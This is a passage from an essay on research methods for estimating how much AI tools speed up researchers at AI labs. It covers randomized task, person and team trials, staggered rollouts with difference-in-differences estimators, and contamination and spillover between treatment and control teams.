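A lab could combine the two designs by drawing its tasks from real research but fixing them in advance. Someone who isn't taking part would prepare matched pairs of tasks, such as replicating the main result of each of two papers, or tuning each of two training runs to reach a target with the same amount of compute. Each researcher would get one pair, and a coin flip would decide which task allowed AI. Other researchers would get the same pair with the assignment reversed, so a slight difference in difficulty wouldn't always favor the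 same condition. Graders would score the results without knowing which came from AI-assisted work.

If each of the 240 researchers in the hypothetical lab did one pair of tasks, the trial would have 480 tasks. METR's published interval implies that the unexplained variation in log time had a standard deviation of about 0.6. With the same variation, a true speedup of 1.5 times would usually produce an estimate between about 1.3 and 1.7. Research tasks probably vary more than that, since some experiments fail. But if each task took a day, the trial would take less than 1% of the researchers' working year, so a lab could make it larger.

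Chan and colleagues propose a trial with three groups: people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working alone. All three would do AI research tasks, which could come from existing benchmarks. If AI alone does best, there is more potential for automation. If people with AI do best, people still contribute something, but what they contribute depends on the rules for working together, so Chan and colleagues want to fix those rules beforehand. If a person mostly checks the AI's work, an advantage over AI alone suggests that the checking improves results, but it would not be evidence of this if the two split up the work and never interacted. Recruiting skilled people is the main expense, so adding an AI-only group is cheap wherever human results already exist.

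Converting the AI-only group's scores into a speedup for researchers requires data on how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves (METR, 2026). An agent that succeeds half the time could save hours on a task if wrong answers are obvious, but no time if checking takes as long as doing the work. METR's screen recordings from 2025 contain this kind of data, and a lab could collect it from the people working with AI.

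The sprint described in *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) resembles the three-group trial but can't answer the same question. Three teams of four applied AI researchers had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper with AI's help. Once the problem was defined, an automated system spent the remaining time attempting it without human intervention. The paper says that this was not a controlled comparison. No team worked without AI, and the automated system started later, with the problem already defined. The teams reported that AI's output was hard to verify and combine under the deadline, which a lab would have to consider when setting its own time limits.

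Chan and colleagues note that their proposal inherits many weaknesses of AI benchmarks, including sensitivity to the test's setup and a poor match with real research, where goals are vague and projects depend on one another. They add that results from different years are hard to compare because the participants differ, and the gap between the groups depends on the participants' expertise. A lab that repeated the trial with each new model would have to keep the participants' experience similar, or it might credit a stronger model for a change caused by less experienced participants.

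The choice of tasks also affects which group does better. Chan and colleagues expect long, ambiguous problems to favor people working with AI, and well-defined work that can be split into parallel parts to favor AI alone. Tasks that fit into a day and have a clear target are mostly well defined. A trial that uses such tasks would measure how quickly researchers can replicate a given paper, but not whether AI helps them decide which paper is worth replicating, because whoever prepared the tasks has already made that decision.

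## Trials that randomize people or teams

To find out whether AI helps researchers decide what is worth doing, a trial has to leave that decision to them and follow them long enough to see how their choices turn out. The trial therefore has to randomly assign the tool to people or teams for weeks or months, instead of randomizing each task.

### Larger units, and fewer of them

Suppose a researcher's four-month project consists of a hundred tasks, and a coin flip decides for each task whether she may use AI. The project ends up half-assisted, which doesn't show how it would have gone with AI throughout. She also can't reorganize her work around a tool she can use for only some tasks. If she had it every day, she might stop planning experiments in detail, because running five variants had become easier than working out which one to run. A trial that assigns the tool to people captures such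 changes, whether they help or hurt. It also avoids the problem of timing tasks while agents run in parallel, because the lab can count what each person finishes in a quarter.

Randomizing whole teams helps account for AI's effects on teammates. Teammates share code, so a researcher without AI may spend her day using scripts that a colleague's agent wrote. She may also have to review that colleague's extra code. In a trial that randomizes individuals, the extra code then counts as a gain for the treatment group, while the hours she spends reviewing it make the control group look slower. If the whole team has AI, the extra code and the reviewing time both count toward the treatment group's results.

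Randomizing people or teams produces far fewer results, since the hypothetical lab has only 240 researchers and 30 teams to assign. People also no longer serve as their own controls, though the lab can partly make up for this by comparing each person's output during the trial with their output before it.

### Copilot at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes three company trials of GitHub Copilot from 2022 and 2023. Copilot was then an autocomplete tool that suggested code as a developer typed, so the size of its effect is weak evidence of how much current agents help. The trials are more useful for showing what happens when companies randomize their own staff.

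The main outcome was the number of pull requests a developer completed each week. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before they are added to the shared codebase.

| Company | Trial period | Developers | Unit of randomization | Effect of adopting Copilot on pull requests (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Sept. 2022–Apr. 2023 | 1,746 | Person for 616, team for 1,130 | +27.4% (12.9) |
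| Accenture | July–Dec. 2023 | 320 | Person | +17.9% (18.7) |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | Sept.–Oct. 2023 | 3,054 | Team | +54.0% (42.6) |
| Combined | | 4,867 after exclusions | | +26.1% (10.3) |

The combined estimate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%, which is wide for a study of almost five thousand people. Output varied greatly. At Microsoft, developers completed no pull requests in more than 60% of weeks, and the highest count for a single week was 892.

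Most of the developers worked at the manufacturer, but its data received only about 6% of the weight in the combined estimate. The manufacturer invited its teams to use Copilot in random order, all within six weeks, which left little time to compare teams that had Copilot with teams still waiting for it.

Microsoft ran a longer trial but had trouble getting people to use Copilot. It told the treatment group about the tool in an email, and 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%. By then the control group had heard about AI coding tools and was asking for access, and Microsoft ended the trial early in April. Accenture offered training and had managers encourage their teams to use Copilot, and a little over 60% of its treatment group adopted it.

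Because take-up was low, the estimated effect of offering Copilot to developers at Microsoft was much smaller than the estimated effect of adopting it. Over the first 29 weeks, developers in the treatment group completed 3.9% more pull requests than those in the control group. This is the intention-to-treat effect, which compares the groups as the company assigned them, whether or not anyone used the tool. Over those weeks, adoption averaged only about 18 percentage points higher in the treatment group. If the whole difference in output came from people who adopted Copilot because of the offer, their output rose by about 3.9% / 0.18, or 22%, which is the complier effect. Dividing by 0.18 also enlarges the uncertainty, and neither estimate is statistically significant.

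The figures in the table are also complier effects, but Cui and colleagues gave more weight to the weeks in which adoption differed most between the groups. This is sensible for a trial in which that difference appeared late and then shrank. Without the weights, though, the combined estimate is 18.7% with a standard error of 15.1, which is compatible with no effect. The companies ran the trials for their own business purposes and nobody registered an analysis plan beforehand, so readers can't check that Cui and colleagues chose the weights before seeing the results.

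At Microsoft, newer and more junior staff seemed to gain more. Pull requests rose by 39% among developers who had been at the company for less than the median time and by 13% among the rest. They rose by 40% among junior developers and by 7% among senior ones. Neither difference is statistically significant. A lab should still plan for the possibility that senior staff gain less, since an average over all staff could hide a small effect on the few senior people who choose its research directions.

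Accenture also started an earlier trial in April 2023 but abandoned it after laying off 19,000 employees that month, including 42% of the participants. Among the 204 who stayed, the estimated effect on pull requests was a 39% decrease, with a standard error of 37. Including their data lowers the combined estimate to 21.3%. Longer trials are more likely to be disrupted by staffing changes like this.

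Even when teams were randomized, Cui and colleagues counted each developer's pull requests. They adjusted the standard errors because teammates got the tool together. Their results therefore don't show whether a team with Copilot finished its products any sooner.

### Two teams and a robot dog

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) compared the results of two teams, only one of which could use Claude. The company randomly assigned eight of its researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, to the two teams of four. Each team spent a day trying to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball.

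The teams first steered the robot with the manufacturer's controller, then connected their own computers to it and wrote a program to drive it, and finally tried to make it find and fetch the ball by itself. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Only the team with Claude came close to getting the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

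Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors, where much of the information online was wrong. The team without Claude gave up on the easiest method after reading a false claim, and was stuck until the organizers gave it a hint. But the team without Claude was faster at writing its control program and at working out how to track the robot's position.

With two teams, there is only one result for each condition. If Claude had made no difference, the better team would still have had a 50% chance of being the one with Claude. There were 70 ways to divide the eight people into the two groups, but Anthropic observed only one. Luck can easily affect such a comparison. In the first phase, the team with Claude was faster even without using it, because it happened to get the robot's only standalone controller while the other team had to download a phone app.

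Anthropic also analyzed what the participants said during the day and reported that the team without Claude expressed more negative emotion (p = 0.0017). Comparing just two teams can't produce a p-value that small, so the calculation must have treated several observations from the same team as independent. They aren't independent, because teammates share setbacks. For example, the team without Claude was nearly hit by the other team's robot.

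The comparison is better evidence of how AI might change a team's work. Members of the team with Claude mostly worked in parallel, each with their own AI assistant, while members of the team without it consulted one another more and asked 44% more questions. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects such as controlling the robot in plain English. A trial that timed separate tasks would miss these differences, and a larger trial of teams could check whether they occur regularly. Anthropic notes that its participants used Claude every day and found working without it strange. The performance of the team without Claude may therefore understate what a team accustomed to working without AI could do.

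Project Fetch lasted a day because Anthropic found it hard to pull colleagues away from work for longer. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett and colleagues, 2026) also lasted one day but had far more participants. In August 2026, the researchers individually randomized 6,806 employees of an Indian IT company to no AI, a weaker set of AI models or a stronger one. The company removed everyone's existing AI access without warning. Participants had seven hours for 14 programming tasks, scored by hidden tests. The researchers also had the same models attempt every task alone. They have registered the design but not posted results. With so many participants, the estimates should be precise even for subgroups, but people had set tasks and only one day, so they could not choose projects or develop new habits.

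### When the outcome is research

A trial with social scientists comes closer to measuring research itself. In March 2026, Lyttelton and Wilmers at MIT recruited researchers who work with quantitative data and had written an empirical paper in the previous six months. Anthropic and the Gates Foundation funded the study, and Anthropic donated the AI accounts. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports the results.

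*Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (Faisal, 2026) describes a trial that offered 400 people who did not regularly use coding agents two months of free access to Claude Code. The control group had 560 people, and about 80% of each group answered the final survey after six months. The treatment group had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group. It had also submitted or posted 3.5% more papers, with a confidence interval from −6.4% to +14.5%.

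The interval for papers includes an increase as large as the increase in projects, so the result doesn't show that AI helps people start research but not finish it. Six months is also a short time in social science, and many of the extra projects may not have produced papers yet.

The treatment was also weaker than going from no AI to AI, because people in the control group could use AI too, and many did. For data analysis, 42% of the treatment group used it, compared with 35% of the control group. For data cleaning, it was 34% and 25%. After the free months ended, 31% of the treatment group paid for the plan that includes Claude Code, as did 14% of the control group. The trial measured the effect of a free offer at a time when the use of agents was already spreading, and full-time use could have a much larger effect.

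The study also followed 248 researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own. Compared with nonadopters, they started 24% more projects, posted 27% more papers, and wrote papers that scored 0.28 standard deviations higher for quality. In a pre-trial survey described in Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), users of coding agents had posted about 75% more working papers than others in the same field and career stage. A developer that compared its keenest AI users with the rest of its staff would get similar figures. The much smaller effect on papers in the randomized groups suggests the early adopters were more productive to begin with, though they had also used the tools for longer and probably more heavily.

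Another trial allows more time for papers to appear. In *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being*, Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla (2026) plan to assign 128 economists, mostly doctoral students and junior women, to one of two tools for about two years. The treatment group gets a specialized suite that gives structured feedback on papers, and the control group gets feedback from a general-purpose AI. The main outcomes include papers submitted and published. The trial is due to end in June 2028 and has no results yet.

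Everyone in the trial has some AI, as they would in a lab testing a new internal model against last year's. But general-purpose AI will probably improve a lot before 2028. If the control group's tool improves with it, the difference between the groups may shrink even if the suite works as intended. With 64 people in each group, the trial is also likely to miss any effect smaller than medium-sized.

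### What to count

Each of these trials needs something to count, and AI can raise any of the usual counts without a matching rise in progress.

Pull requests are a convenient measure because companies record them automatically. Cui and colleagues argue that a company's habits keep the typical size of its pull requests fairly stable. That was plausible for an autocomplete tool, but an agent can easily split one change into five. More code also needs more review. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies, comparing those that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents increased pull requests by 23%, but the number of issues resolved, meaning bugs fixed or features put into use, did not rise significantly. The data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code for revision.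 The companies chose when to adopt, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, but a trial that counted only pull requests would have missed the gap between pull requests and resolved issues.

Papers have passed more of the steps that matter, but they are getting easier to produce. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) built an automated workflow that developed new extensions of 923 published economics articles. If someone wrote up each extension as a paper, the count of papers would rise by hundreds, even if the new papers added little to the field.

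Grading the papers helps somewhat. In the social science trial, Claude Opus 5.5 scored them on six aspects of quality and found no difference between the groups. Any bias the grader had toward papers that a related model helped write would have raised the treatment group's scores, so it can't explain this result.

AI can also change the conclusions of research without changing the amount of research. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists analyze data with an AI agent. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor. The specialists chose the agent's favored option 86% of the time. If many researchers in a lab defer to the same model, they may produce more results while exploring a narrower range of ideas, and a count of their results would show only the increase.

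For an AI developer, a natural unit of research output is an accepted change to the training recipe, meaning the data, methods and settings it uses to train its models. Such changes are closer to algorithmic progress than code or papers are, but counting them can also mislead. Suppose a lab adopts any change that beats the current recipe in a test run by a margin that a useless change would reach 5% of the time. Without AI, a group of researchers tests 110 ideas, of which 10 are good and 100 are useless. If the test catches every good idea, the lab accepts about 15 changes. With AI, the group tests the same 110 ideas plus 200 useless ones, and the lab accepts about 25 changes. This is two thirds more than before, but the extra changes don't improve the lab's models.

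Accepted changes differ in value even when they all work. Five changes that each make training 1% more efficient add up to about 5%, half the gain from a single 10% change. The lab would do better to rerun the accepted changes and measure how much computing power each one saves in reaching the same capability than to count them. It should test them together as well as separately, because two changes may fix the same problem. It should also test them at more than one scale, because some improvements disappear in larger models. The people scoring the changes shouldn't know which group proposed them. These reruns would use compute that both groups want for their own research.

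## Staggered rollouts and difference-in-differences

A lab that doesn't want to keep a new tool from half its teams for months can use a staggered rollout, giving the tool to different teams at different times. If some teams get it in March and the rest in May, the later teams can serve as a control group for two months. The electronics manufacturer in the Copilot trials chose the order at random, but companies often base it on something else, such as which teams asked first, so the groups may differ from the start. Economists usually handle this with difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed instead of their final results.

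### Two groups and two periods

Suppose the hypothetical lab gives a new model to 15 of its 30 teams at the start of April. The table shows how many experiments the average team completes in a month.

| | March | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams with the new model from April | 24 | 32 | +8 |
| Other teams | 12 | 16 | +4 |
| Difference | 12 | 16 | +4 |

In April, the teams with the new model completed 16 more experiments than the other teams, but they were already 12 ahead in March. They completed 8 more than they had in March, but the other teams improved by 4 without the model, perhaps because the lab had bought more compute. Subtracting the other teams' increase of 4 from the increase of 8 gives a difference-in-differences estimate of 4 experiments.

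This estimate is right only if the early teams would also have improved by 4 without the model. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) explains that this assumption, called parallel trends, allows the early teams to be better than the others as long as they weren't going to improve faster anyway. The estimate also assumes no anticipation, meaning that knowing the model was coming didn't change how the early teams worked in March.

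Trends can be parallel in percentage terms without being parallel in absolute numbers. Both groups in the table grew by a third. If extra compute raises every team's output by the same percentage, rather than by the same number of experiments, the early teams would have reached 32 without the model, and it had no effect. The table doesn't show which scale is right. Roth and colleagues expect trends to be parallel on both scales mainly when assignment is random.

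### What earlier months can show

If the lab also has records for January and February, it can check whether the two groups were already diverging. Researchers often accept the design if a statistical test finds no significant divergence, but trends can be parallel until March and separate in April for a reason other than the model. Roth and colleagues repeat the example that boys and girls grow at similar rates until about age 13, when their heights diverge, but bar mitzvahs don't cause the divergence. Similarly, a lab might give the model first to teams that are about to start a major project, which could itself change their output.

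The test can also miss a divergence that is already there. Suppose the early teams are steadily pulling ahead and the model has no effect. If the estimates before and after the release are equally precise, a divergence that the test would detect half the time will also produce a false, statistically significant effect half the time. In simulations from *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) with a sample of 1,000, the test detected a divergence of 0.05 standard deviations per period in only 63% of runs. A lab with 30 teams would be much less likely to detect it.

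Passing the pre-trends test can even be a bad sign. Suppose the early teams were already pulling ahead but happened to have a poor March. The poor month hides the trend, which leads the lab to accept the design, and also makes the jump from March to April look larger. *Should We Adjust for the Test for Pre-trends in Difference-in-Difference Designs?* (2018) shows that when trends differ, the estimates that pass the test tend to be particularly bad.

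It is more useful to report how large a divergence would overturn the result. If the gap between the groups never changed by more than one experiment from month to month before April, the estimate of 4 stays positive unless the trends diverged by more than four times as much in April. Readers can then judge whether a divergence that large is plausible, given how the lab picked the early teams. Roth and colleagues describe a formal version of this approach that also allows for uncertainty about the earlier trends.

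### Comparing late adopters with early ones

When groups adopt at several different dates, researchers have often analyzed them with a single regression, known as two-way fixed effects:

output = (team's usual level) + (change common to all teams that month) + β × (1 if the team has the tool) + error

β is the estimated effect of the tool. The regression works if the tool has the same effect on every team in every month. The estimate can be badly wrong if the effect grows as people learn to use the tool, because the regression partly uses teams that already have the tool as controls for teams that are just getting it.

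Suppose one team gets the tool in month 1. The tool raises that team's output by 10 points in the first month, and the gain grows by 10 points each month after that. A second team gets the tool in month 4 and follows the same path, while a third does not have it yet. Without the tool, no team's output would change.

| Gain from the tool | Month 3 | Month 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early team | 30 | 40 | +10 |
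| Second team | 0 | 10 | +10 |
| Third team | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the early team serves as the control for the second team, the estimated effect is 10 − 10 = 0, even though the tool raised the second team's output by 10. If the early team's gain had risen by 15 that month, the estimate would have been −5.

The regression mixes such comparisons with sound ones. Suppose the lab has data on only the first two teams, from month 0, before either had the tool, to month 6. β then equals the average gap between the teams in the months when only one has the tool, minus the average gap in the other months. The first average is 20, over months 1 to 3. The second is 22.5, because the gap is zero in month 0 and 30 in each of months 4 to 6. The regression therefore estimates an effect of −2.5, although the tool helped both teams in every month they had it, by 30 points on average.

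Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, avoid this problem by never using a group as a control once it has the treatment. They estimate a separate effect for each group and month. For a group that gets the tool in month g, the effect in a later month t is:

effect(g, t) = (the group's average change from month g − 1 to month t) − (the average change over the same months among the controls)

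The controls can be groups that never get the tool or, if everyone eventually gets it, groups that don't have it yet in month t. With the third team as the control, the second team's effect in month 4 is 10 − 0 = 10, which is correct. The lab can then average the separate effects in whatever way suits its question, for example by time since adoption to see whether the gain grows.

Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess offer another repair in *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021). They fit the team and month terms using only untreated observations, predict what each treated team would have done without the treatment, and subtract that prediction from what it actually did. This imputation method uses all the months before treatment as a baseline instead of just the last one. That often makes it more precise, but trends have to be parallel for longer.

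The older regression often gives similar answers in practice. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to reanalyze 1,430 specifications from 116 economics papers. The sign of the estimate changed in 14.9% of comparisons with a method like Callaway and Sant'Anna's and in 12.0% with imputation. Some of these changes were noise. The newer methods were also less precise, with standard errors 40% and 9% larger on average, respectively.

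Disagreements were more common in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (Proserpio, 2026), which repeated the exercise with studies from business journals. The sign changed in 25.1% and 18.0% of comparisons. Many of the disagreements came from data in which units entered and left, or in which every unit was eventually treated. A lab's rollout would probably have both features, because labs reorganize their teams and eventually give everyone the tool, so the loss of precision is worth accepting.

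### Drawing lots for the order

If the lab randomly chooses which teams get the AI tools first, the early teams will not differ on average from those still waiting. The lab then doesn't have to assume parallel trends, but it still has to rule out anticipation.

Random timing also gives the lab a simple test of whether a result could be due to chance. Suppose the lab gives the model to ten teams in month 1, ten in month 3 and the last ten in month 5. There are more than five trillion ways to assign the teams to those dates. The lab can shuffle the dates many times on a computer and count how often a shuffled rollout produces an estimate as large as the real one. If the model has no effect on any team, this test has the intended rate of false positives even with few teams.

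The lab can also make better use of its earlier records. Roth and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, start from a formula that, with only two periods, is:

effect = (difference between the groups after adoption) − β × (difference between the groups before adoption)

In this formula, β is the weight placed on past output. Difference-in-differences sets it to 1, while a simple comparison after adoption sets it to 0. If the timing is random, any fixed β gives an unbiased estimate, so the lab can choose the β that gives the most precise estimate. When a team's past output predicts its future output poorly, subtracting the whole earlier difference mostly adds noise.

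Roth and Sant'Anna estimate the best weights from the data. They applied their method to a randomized rollout of a training program for Chicago police officers and got standard errors between 1.4 and 8.4 times smaller than with Callaway and Sant'Anna's method. They could rule out reductions in complaints of more than 13%, whereas the earlier analysis could rule out only reductions of more than 33%. A lab with 30 teams would have much less data for estimating the weights, so it might gain less from the method.

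Randomizing the order in which teams get the tool doesn't fix the older regression. In the example with two teams, swapping which team goes first still gives an estimate of −2.5, because both teams respond to the tool in the same way. The lab should still avoid using teams that already have the tool as controls.

### Cursor in open-source projects

In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) applied these methods to the nonrandomized spread of the AI code editor Cursor among open-source projects. They found 806 GitHub projects that had stored Cursor settings files, and used the date of the first such file as each project's adoption date. Most adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025.

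To find a control group, He and colleagues estimated how likely a project was to adopt Cursor in a given month, based on its age and its activity in each of the previous six months. The monthly history let them distinguish a growing project from a shrinking one that was equally active at the time. They matched each adopter with three projects that never adopted Cursor but had a similar estimated probability of doing so and the same main programming language. Some adopters shared matches, which left 1,380 distinct control projects.

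Even after matching, the average adopter had about 1,076 pull requests when it adopted Cursor, while the average control had 266. He et al. therefore relied on difference-in-differences, using the imputation method, to account for the remaining imbalance. Some control projects probably used other AI tools, so the study compares Cursor with ordinary practice at the time rather than with work done without AI.

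In the first month after adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, and commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 55%. Both gains had disappeared after two months. Over the whole period after adoption, projects added 28.6% more lines on average, while the 2.6% increase in commits was not statistically significant. But code complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to understand, rose by 41.6%, warnings from an automated code checker rose by 30.3%, and both stayed high.

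A study that ended after one month would have made Cursor look much more useful than it turned out to be. He and colleagues found evidence that more complex code slowed later work, but by their estimates complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel the gain. They think some developers probably also lost their initial enthusiasm and used Cursor less.

The evidence is stronger for the brief rise in output than for the lasting rise in complexity. When He and colleagues used Callaway and Sant'Anna's method instead, the pattern in output was similar, but complexity fell by 3.8% and warnings by 10.5%, and neither change was statistically significant. They suggest this method was too noisy because many of the groups that adopted in the same month had fewer than 100 projects.

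The main analysis adjusts for the size of the codebase after adoption, while the alternative adjusts only for characteristics measured before adoption. Cursor may itself have changed the size of the codebase, and Roth and colleagues warn that adjusting for something the treatment may have affected can bias an estimate. The older regression showed a significant 17.8% rise in commits that neither newer method showed. He and colleagues think the rise probably appeared because the regression's controls included projects that already had Cursor.

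### Releasing a new model inside a lab

An AI lab would know exactly who had access to which model and when, so it wouldn't need to infer this from files. It might already be planning to release the model in phases, which one expert told Paskov and colleagues would make the experiment cheap. But the lab would have reasons to choose the order itself.

A developer might give the model to its strongest teams first, because their work matters most. This is fine if those teams are more productive than the others by a constant amount, but not if they are also improving faster. If the developer instead starts with teams that have fallen behind, some of them will just have had an unlucky month, and their return to normal will look like an effect of the model.

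If the keenest teams get the model first, the estimate may be accurate for them but too high for the whole lab. Callaway and Sant'Anna allow for the possibility that those who benefit most adopt first. Suppose half the teams are keen and gain 40% from the model, while the other half gain 10%. The average gain is 25%, but a lab that studied only the keen teams would report 40%. A reasonable compromise is to give a few high-priority teams the model immediately, leave them out of the analysis, and decide by lottery when the rest get it, though the result then applies only to the teams in the lottery.

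Anticipation can make a model seem to help when it doesn't. Suppose a team usually finishes 20 tasks a month. When it hears that a better model is coming, it postpones five of them, so it finishes 15 that month and 25 the next. Compared with a team that finishes 20 in both months, it seems to have gained 10 tasks from the model, even though the model may have had no effect. Teams still waiting for access may also postpone work, which distorts the control group. If the lab announces the dates a month ahead, Roth and Sant'Anna suggest counting the treatment as starting a month earlier. The month of 15 tasks then becomes part of the treatment period and offsets the month of 25. The lab could also tell teams their dates only shortly before they get access.

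The model may change during the study. Suppose the first group of teams gets model A in month 1, and the lab replaces it with model B in month 4. If the group's gain rises that month, the cause could be the better model or the teams' additional practice. Paskov and colleagues note that if everyone in the treatment group switches at once, the comparison can still be valid, but it measures the effect of access to a changing system. If only some of them switch, people assigned to the same treatment are getting different ones.

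A staggered rollout can help separate the two explanations. In month 4, the group that started in month 1 and the group that started in month 3 both have model B, but the first group has had more practice with AI. If the order was random, a difference between their gains suggests practice matters. The lab could also keep model A unchanged for the whole study, but then the treatment group would be working with an outdated model by the end.

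The comparison ends when the last teams get access. In the rollout with groups starting in months 1, 3 and 5, the lab can estimate effects only through month 4, by which time the first group has had the model for four months and the second for two. The estimate would miss any effect that takes half a year to appear, such as the result of choosing better projects. After month 5, the lab could only compare periods. To measure longer-term effects, it would have to give some teams access later.

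When the lab releases its next model, it can repeat the staggered rollout, using teams that still have the previous model as the control group. A series of these rollouts could extend the comparison further back than any single trial. If each of four successive models makes teams 1.15 times as productive as the one before, and the gains multiply, the total gain is about 1.75 times. But each estimate would cover only the first few months of a model's use, and errors in the same direction would accumulate. Overestimating each of the four factors by 5% would inflate the total by about 22%.

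## Spillovers and contamination between research teams

A team that is still waiting for a new model is a good control only if it works the way it would have if nobody had the model. In an AI lab, this condition can fail through contamination, where members of the control group use the model anyway, or through spillover, where they follow the rules but are still helped or hurt by what their colleagues do with it. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, give a workplace example of each. Their example of contamination is employees without a tool hearing about it from colleagues and starting to use it informally, and their example of spillover is an employee who has the tool sharing AI-written templates with teammates who don't.

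Contamination makes a useful tool look less useful, and it usually shows up in the lab's logs. Spillover can bias the estimate in either direction and is much harder to detect.

### Control staff who use the tool

One expert told Paskov and colleagues that cheating would probably be more common in AI trials than in drug trials, because patients who don't get the drug usually can't obtain it elsewhere. A researcher in the control group at an AI lab can ask a colleague to run an agent for her, and she has a good reason to do so if her promotion depends on her results. Contamination is common even in medicine. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* found that in mental health trials, about one in eight people in the control group typically received the treatment.

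Suppose AI doubles output per hour, and the treatment group uses it for all its work. If control teams use it for 30% of their working hours, their output is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3 times what it would have been without AI. The measured effect is then 2 / 1.3, or about 1.54, instead of 2. This underestimate grows with the tool's true effect.

| True effect of AI on output | Control group's output | Measured effect |
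|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.15 | 1.30 times |
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.54 times |
| 5 times | 2.2 | 2.27 times |
| 10 times | 3.7 | 2.70 times |

With this much contamination, the measured speedup cannot exceed 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3 times, however good the tool is. If the tool made a lab's staff a little over 5 times as fast, that would be enough to double overall AI progress on Redwood Research's numbers. But the lab would measure a speedup of only about 2.3 times in this trial, and could wrongly conclude that the tool was nowhere near doubling overall progress.

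The measured effect also depends on whether the 30% is a share of hours or of tasks. If control teams use AI for 30% of their tasks, a tool that halves the time per task cuts their total time to 85%. Their output rises to only 1.18 times its level without AI, and the measured effect is 1.7. A lab that wants to measure contamination in its trial therefore has to log hours of AI use as well as which tasks involved AI.

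### Colleagues who help or get in the way

Control teams that don't use the tool still share a codebase, a training recipe and a pool of reviewers with teams that do. The table lists the main spillover channels. "Too small" and "too large" are relative to a comparison with control teams in a lab where nobody has the tool.

| What happens | Control teams' output | Measured effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
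| Treated teams speed up shared code or infrastructure | Rises | Too small |
| Treated teams add bugs or complexity to shared code | Falls | Too large |
| Treated teams' discoveries enter the common training recipe | Rises | Too small |
| AI reviews everyone's code, or treated teams build tools for everyone | Rises | Too small |
| Treated colleagues pass on good prompts | Rises, if controls have an older AI tool | Too small |
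| Treated teams send control teams more code to review | Falls | Too large |

Sharing prompts counts as spillover only if the control group is allowed some AI. If it is allowed none, its members could use a shared prompt only by breaking the rules. Competition for experiment compute can also cause spillover, hurting control teams even if they never read their colleagues' code.

There is some evidence that extra review work reduces reviewers' own output. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied open-source projects owned by Microsoft around the first release of GitHub Copilot in 2021. They compared projects and contributors using programming languages that Copilot officially supported with those using other languages. Less active contributors made 43.5% more commits. The core contributors, who maintain the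 projects, reviewed 6.5% more code, and their own commits fell by 19%. The extra reviewing seems too small to explain the whole fall, unless each review also became much slower. The core contributors could use Copilot too, so the study doesn't cleanly measure the effect on people without the tool, but the same thing could easily happen to a control team of senior researchers.

A lab can't assume that the biases will cancel. If AI doubles the treatment group's output while review work cuts the control teams' output by 20%, the estimated effect is 2.5x instead of 2x. If better shared code also raises that reduced output by a quarter, the estimate is 2x, but only because the two biases happen to be equal in size.

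A comparison between groups misses effects that reach everyone at once. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had asked them to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. He and colleagues compared developers whose AI use changed with coworkers observed in the same months, and estimated a gain of about 1.5 times from adopting and using AI.

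All developers shared the rest of the increase, which came mostly in early 2026. AI may have caused some of it. For example, after the target was set, 82% of pull requests got an automated review, whether or not the author used AI that month. AI's estimated effect on the company's output therefore ranges from 1.5 times, if AI caused none of the shared increase, to 2.09 times, if it caused all of it.

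The true effect could be smaller than even the lower figure. Developers chose when to start using AI, and the imputation method puts the average effect of adoption at only 14%, while Callaway and Sant'Anna's method puts it at 18%. Review work may also have slowed the developers in the comparison group, which would inflate the estimate. The company's pull requests had more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

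### One model for both groups

The model itself is the extreme case of a shared effect. Suppose that during a trial, the treatment group's changes to the training recipe cut the compute needed for a given capability by 20%, and the control group's changes cut it by 10%. The lab merges them all. If the changes don't overlap, the next model needs 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% as much compute for that capability, a saving of 28%.

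If AI had made no difference and each group had found a saving of 10%, the total would have been 19%. AI's contribution is the gap between 28% and 19%. Comparing the groups would not reveal this gap, because they share one model and the difference between them is zero whether or not AI helped. Chan and colleagues propose that companies track the yearly reduction in compute needed to reach a given level of performance. That would be a good measure of a lab's progress, and in this example it would show the 28%. But nobody could observe the 19%, because it is the saving that would have occurred if AI had made no difference.

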